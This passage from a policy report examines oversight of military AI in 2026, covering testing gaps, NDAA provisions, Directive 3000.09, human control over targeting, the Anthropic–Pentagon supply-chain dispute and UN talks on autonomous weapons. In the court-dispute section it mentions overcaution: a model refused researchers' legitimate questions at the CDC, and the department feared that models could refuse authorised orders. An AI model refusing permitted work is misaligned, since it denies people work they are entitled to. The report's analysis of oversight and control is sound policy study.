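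The department has few people to help these teams. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

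Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two answers that bear directly on testing. The Marine Corps reported that it had no responsible-AI tools on classified networks, where an agent that drafts orders would work. The Air Force reported that it lacked enough information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

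The department has also cut the independent office that tests major weapons before they reach troops. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though staffing had recovered to 45 by September. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, and by February 2026 they included only 15 of about 110 active fast-track programmes for new weapons. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or being cancelled, and GAO did not identify any fielded weapon with a fault that the office would have caught. But testers told GAO they now had more programmes to cover, often outside their expertise.

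Outsiders will also find it harder to notice problems, because the department scrapped its public reports on weapons testing in August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress ordered some of the missing work in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 and contains three relevant sections.

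Section 1533 tells the department to set up a team, led by its chief AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and security requirements, and the team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the text, which sets these deadlines:

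| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

The last deadline falls just over two years after the act became law. If METR's trend since 2023 continues, time horizons would grow about 50-fold in that time. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, criticise the long timetable and point out that Congress set no performance thresholds. They understand that a number in a statute could soon be out of date, but without one the department will choose the standard by which it judges its own systems.

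The section also doesn't require anyone to finish an assessment before connecting a system. Assessments are compulsory only for "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year and a link to an important information system. A 40-person planning staff could connect an agent to a command network without the agent meeting that definition. By July 2026, according to Edwards, the department's GenAI.mil platform had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents. The platform exceeds the 500-user minimum, but the act doesn't specify whether each agent on it counts as a separate system.

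Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people in most intellectual work). By 31 January 2027, the committee must give Congress a report on how to evaluate and adopt such systems and how to keep appropriate human decision-making. It has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due.

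Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, and standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before buying them. This comes closest to requiring tests before integration, but the section, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, sets no deadline. The uses it names, translation and object recognition, are also much simpler than an agent's work. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which listed specific risks for agencies to reduce.

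These rules might not fully cover the summarising agent. Section 6603 would apply while the agent worked for the intelligence agency, but it doesn't cover bodies outside the intelligence community, such as an army planning staff. Section 1533 might not require an assessment on the command network if the agent had too few users there.

Little public evidence shows how far the department has carried out the act. The committee on advanced AI was due by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it existed. The department doesn't have to announce the committee, so it may still have met the deadline. Congress should have received a briefing within 30 days of the assessment team's creation, but that briefing doesn't have to be public either. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements for frontier models already in use (Vincent,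 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### Federal tests before release

The federal government can also test a model before its developer releases it, which might save each department from repeating the same work. Since 2024, voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have allowed a Commerce Department centre to examine new models before and after release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a wider regime for the most advanced models, but it is also voluntary.

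At a White House meeting shortly before 4 October 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord in which they promised "four layers of controls and audits". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board among them. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", but violating them would not be illegal. He then created a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Senator Mark Warner said it was still unclear whether its leader would have any role in reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

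Section 1533 requires the department's framework to include a way to accept assessments by other federal agencies, so these tests could be used in defence. Accepting them would make sense for questions about the model itself, such as whether it can help with cyberattacks or how easily someone can jailbreak it. But a federal tester, like the developer, doesn't know how a particular staff will use the model, so the department would still have to run the 3,000 trials on supply orders itself.

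## Which decisions AI may be given, and who sets the limits

A logistics agent that passes 3,000 trials has shown that it rarely fails, but someone still has to decide whether an AI system should send orders to troops at all. Governments may want to reserve some decisions for people, however well a system performs. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and one of its main AI suppliers went to court over who may set such limits.

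### Limits by function

A limit by function concerns what a system does, whichever model runs it, so it still applies after a supplier releases a new version. A simple scheme has three levels. For the planning staff, it might look like this:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Forbidden outright | Launching a nuclear weapon; changing its own permissions |
| Allowed with senior approval | Sending orders to units; recommending targets |
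| Open to any unit | Summarising reports; drafting truck schedules |

One reason to forbid a use of AI outright is that no practical test could show that the system is reliable enough. This reason may disappear as models and tests improve. Another reason is that even a system that works perfectly might do something a society doesn't want, such as recording everyone who attends a protest. That danger grows as models improve, because a more capable system would miss fewer people.

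People can evade limits based on function by dividing a decision into small enough steps. An agent that may not choose targets could still rank them, mark the top ten and draft the strike order, leaving an officer only to approve it. So a limit has to cover any use in which the system's output largely determines what people do.

The Biden administration took roughly this approach in October 2024, in a framework for AI in national security. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

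The tier below these bans covered "high-impact" uses, in which an AI's output was a principal basis for a decision with serious consequences, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. These uses required risk assessments, realistic tests and human oversight, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive the requirements. An agent that sent orders to troops would probably have counted as high-impact.

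It is uncertain how much of the framework still applies. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of policies that followed from Biden's main order on AI, and in June 2026 he issued his own memorandum on AI in national security. Because a president issued the framework, a later president could drop it without a vote in Congress.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued its rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last rewrote it in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon's design must leave the people in charge of it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, and the department must test the weapon's hardware and software to make unintended attacks unlikely. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, although many people think it does.

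Senior officials must also approve most new weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before fielding. Some defences against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive therefore mostly puts autonomous weapons in the middle level of the three-level scheme.

How much human judgment is required depends on how the word "appropriate" is interpreted. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) accepts that flexible wording has a military purpose, since weapons and missions differ so much, but warns that it may leave standards of oversight too abstract. Two seconds may be enough for an officer to exercise an appropriate level of judgment over a missile interceptor, but that is much harder to argue when the target is an apartment block.

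The directive was still in force in mid-2026, but senior officials were unhappy with it. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst worried that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive's drafters had not anticipated. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". The administration had asked Congress to raise the budget of the department's group for autonomous warfare from $225 million to $55 billion, a 240-fold increase in one year. Michael's reasons for an update, which included greater capability and lessons from Iran, are compatible with either tighter or looser rules.

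A bigger gap is that the directive covers only weapons. A planning agent is not a weapon, and the department may buy it as office software. If its target list determines which buildings aircraft bomb, it has more influence over the use of force than many weapons do, but the directive's two rounds of senior approval might never apply to it.

### Nuclear launch

Governments agree more on keeping people in charge of nuclear launch than of any other decision. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

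Testing could not replace this ban, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a warning system judges whether the country is under attack once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. If a mistaken launch is acceptable at most once in 10,000 years, the system may be wrong no more than once in about 5 billion judgements. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 16 billion trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble a real nuclear missile attack, which has never happened.

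Outsiders cannot verify the commitments to keep AI from launching weapons, and a ban on launching leaves open what AI may do beforehand. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. If he had believed the report, people would still have decided whether to retaliate, but they would have relied on a machine's error.

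The American promise covers "informing" the president as well as executing the president's decision, so it should apply to warnings. But it requires only that a human take part, and AI is getting closer to the work of informing the president. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Department of Defense's plan for linking its command systems relies on AI to interpret incoming information, and one of its priorities is to include nuclear command and control.

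### An officer with 20 seconds per target

Suppose a targeting system gives an officer a list of 60 buildings, and she has 20 minutes to approve them for air strikes. A proper check takes five minutes per building, because she has to find out how old the latest image is, what stands next door, and whether the building is on the list of protected sites such as hospitals. She can therefore check only four. If she signs for all 60, the system has in effect chosen the other 56.

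Fudan University argues that human judgement matters only when operators have adequate information, enough time, real authority to veto, and records that others can trace. The officer might have good images, complete logs and the formal right to remove any building, and still not have enough time. Her veto may also be weaker than it looks, because if she removes 20 buildings she couldn't check, her commander will probably ask why she is holding up the mission.

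In the war with Iran, American forces used the Maven targeting system in a campaign against 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes, day and night. If each check took one officer an hour, checking every target in that time would require about 14 officers on duty at all times, or more than 40 in eight-hour shifts. These figures don't show how long anyone actually spent on each target.

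In the example, the army is partly to blame for the shortage of time. Buildings don't move, so the staff could have checked most of them weeks earlier and used the 20 minutes to look for changes. They could also have assigned 15 officers to the list instead of one. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the legal duties that already apply to any attack, which include distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm and taking feasible precautions. An army that could easily have assigned more officers would struggle to argue that a proper check wasn't feasible.

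Sometimes there really is little time to decide. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile. In such cases people can exercise control by setting limits beforehand on where, when and against what the weapon may act. A ship's captain might permit the defences to fire for the next hour, only at objects that approach faster than any airliner, within ten kilometres of the ship. This works at sea because speed and direction distinguish missiles from nearly everything else, but no equally simple measurement distinguishes a barracks from a school that used to be part of one.

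A department could test human control by planting false targets in practice lists. If officers working at wartime speed reject 18 out of 20, their approval is a real safeguard, but if they reject only two, the department should treat the system as one that chooses targets by itself, even if it is officially classed as human-controlled. Some systems with a human "in the loop" would probably fail this test because of automation bias.

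### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The argument about who sets the limits became public when the department fell out with Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see how the department used its models.

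At first, the department did not treat the terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei spent the winter exchanging draft contract language with Michael. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled things that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

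When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs. The judge later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

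Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March, four days after announcing it.

The department denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had refused. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the two sides disagreed more about whether a company could put the limits in a contract than about what the department should do.

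### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. The California court blocked the measures on 26 March while it considered the case. In that order, Judge Lin (2026) made clear that the department did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation during a war.

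The final rulings went opposite ways:

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The designation stands |

The first two differences come from the wording of the statutes, so both courts could be right about them, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The third is a direct conflict over the same events.

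The department originally worried that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery. By August it had dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied instead on the concern that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit what the department could do. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. That agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the statute also required malicious intent.

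A commander has good reason to fear that a model will refuse an authorised order during a battle. But testers can check any company's model for this failure beforehand, and a contract clause doesn't make a model refuse orders. The majority's reasoning may also apply beyond AI. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

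Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* calls a rehearing likely because, since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the wider measures.

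### What other companies agreed to

On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for "lawful operational use" of AI on its classified networks. Oracle joined slightly later.

At least two of these companies have limits that resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI published its national security principles on 8 July. Its contracts with the department bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, the third limit goes beyond what Anthropic asked for.

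Reuters reported in April that Google's classified agreement permits the use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement also states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

The department therefore accepted from others something close to what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. The wording may explain this, since "should not" is weaker than a prohibition and "appropriate" supervision could mean almost anything. Another possible explanation is who has the final say when the two sides disagree about what a clause means. Under OpenAI's principles, companies help to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". The public quarrel may also have mattered more than the terms, as the California judge concluded.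 Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the full contracts and negotiating history.

### Leaving the limits to the executive

The people who command the armed forces know the missions, can change a rule within hours, and answer to an elected president. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. His argument is a strong one against a company having a switch it could use during an operation, but Anthropic had no such switch.

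It is weaker as an argument that "lawful" is a sufficient limit. Suppose an analyst needs a day to build a profile of one person from location data, purchases and online posts, all of which are legal to buy. A thousand analysts working 250 days a year could profile 250,000 people, fewer than one American in a thousand. If an AI system needed one minute per profile, a thousand copies could cover all 340 million Americans in about eight months. The law might be the same in both cases, but until now much of the protection for people's privacy has come from the cost of labour.

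The executive also judges its own compliance, often in secret, and can waive its own rules. Hegseth's January strategy set up a board to grant such waivers. The executive could even rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking anyone outside the department.

### Letting companies set limits

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from an understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. The department should want to hear about a model's limits, just as an air force would want to know if a manufacturer believed its helicopter was unsafe above a certain altitude.

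In October, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Companies might then stop warning the department about weaknesses, which would make the department's own tests worse.

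But nobody elected these companies, and a company's limits may change with its owners or its finances. The limits are also harder to maintain when a department has many suppliers. Suppose each of eight companies has a 90% chance of keeping a particular restriction under pressure, independently of the others. The chance that all eight keep it is 0.9^8, or 43%, so at least one will probably drop it, and the department can then send the work to that company. The companies could agree to keep the restriction together, but competition law may prevent this.

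Suppliers' knowledge is therefore better used as evidence than as a veto. A department could require each supplier to state in writing what its model isn't fit for. An official who still wanted to use the model for one of those purposes would have to accept the risk in a signed statement, as the military's system safety standard already requires for other hazards.

### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

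A statute would bind every supplier and both the current and next administrations, and Congress would have to debate it in public. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* proposes putting limits in the annual defence bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put some there in June, in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

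- Operators must be able to supervise autonomous weapons and military AI, intervene, shut a system down and take manual control.
- Systems must record what targets they selected and why.
- The department's independent testing office must check that they work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The department must keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

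The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer drop it on its own. It partly defines "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive never did. But it doesn't specify how much time an officer needs, so the officer with 20 seconds per building might still meet its standard. It doesn't include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

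The committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and wants a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, so it is not trying to slow adoption. Funding is also a problem, because the testing office would get important new duties in a year when the administration has asked to cut its budget by two thirds.

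The House passed its own version on 22 July, by 219 votes to 206. That bill would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The version that the House armed services committee approved in June also contained a framework for deploying new models faster (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). Both chambers therefore want better records of what goes wrong, which makes some form of incident reporting the provision most likely to survive.

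None of this was law by early December, and the two chambers had apparently not published a compromise text. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress takes office in January, so lawmakers had about a month left. The Senate had failed to open debate on its bill on 14 July, when the vote was 50 to 46 and 60 votes were needed. Democrats voted against, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

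The main objection to relying on Congress is delay. A committee with a Republican majority accepted rules that Democrats had largely written, but an unrelated dispute then delayed them for months. Statutes are also hard to amend. A rule that named today's kinds of AI agent might be useless in three years, though a rule about who may launch a nuclear weapon would probably last.

### International agreement and the UN talks

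A country that limits its own AI may worry that its rivals won't limit theirs. A treaty could remove that worry by binding those rivals too. Countries have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Over the next two years, a group of government experts will develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

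Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

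Both reactions are reasonable. The experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference and now have a mandate to finish it. But two years is a long time given the pace of progress METR has measured.

Even a strong treaty would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, because the two looked the same from outside. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't could differ by only one setting, which the owner could change after the inspectors left.

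The talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A system that only recommends targets to an officer would not meet that definition, even if she approved each one in 20 seconds. A treaty limited to such weapons would therefore not cover Maven as the department describes it, or the planning staff's agent.

The states that want binding rules could write a treaty elsewhere, without the consensus rule, as other governments did with landmines in 1997. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution that called for negotiations. Most of the world has joined the landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China have not. If those three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not cover the countries whose AI worries the others most.
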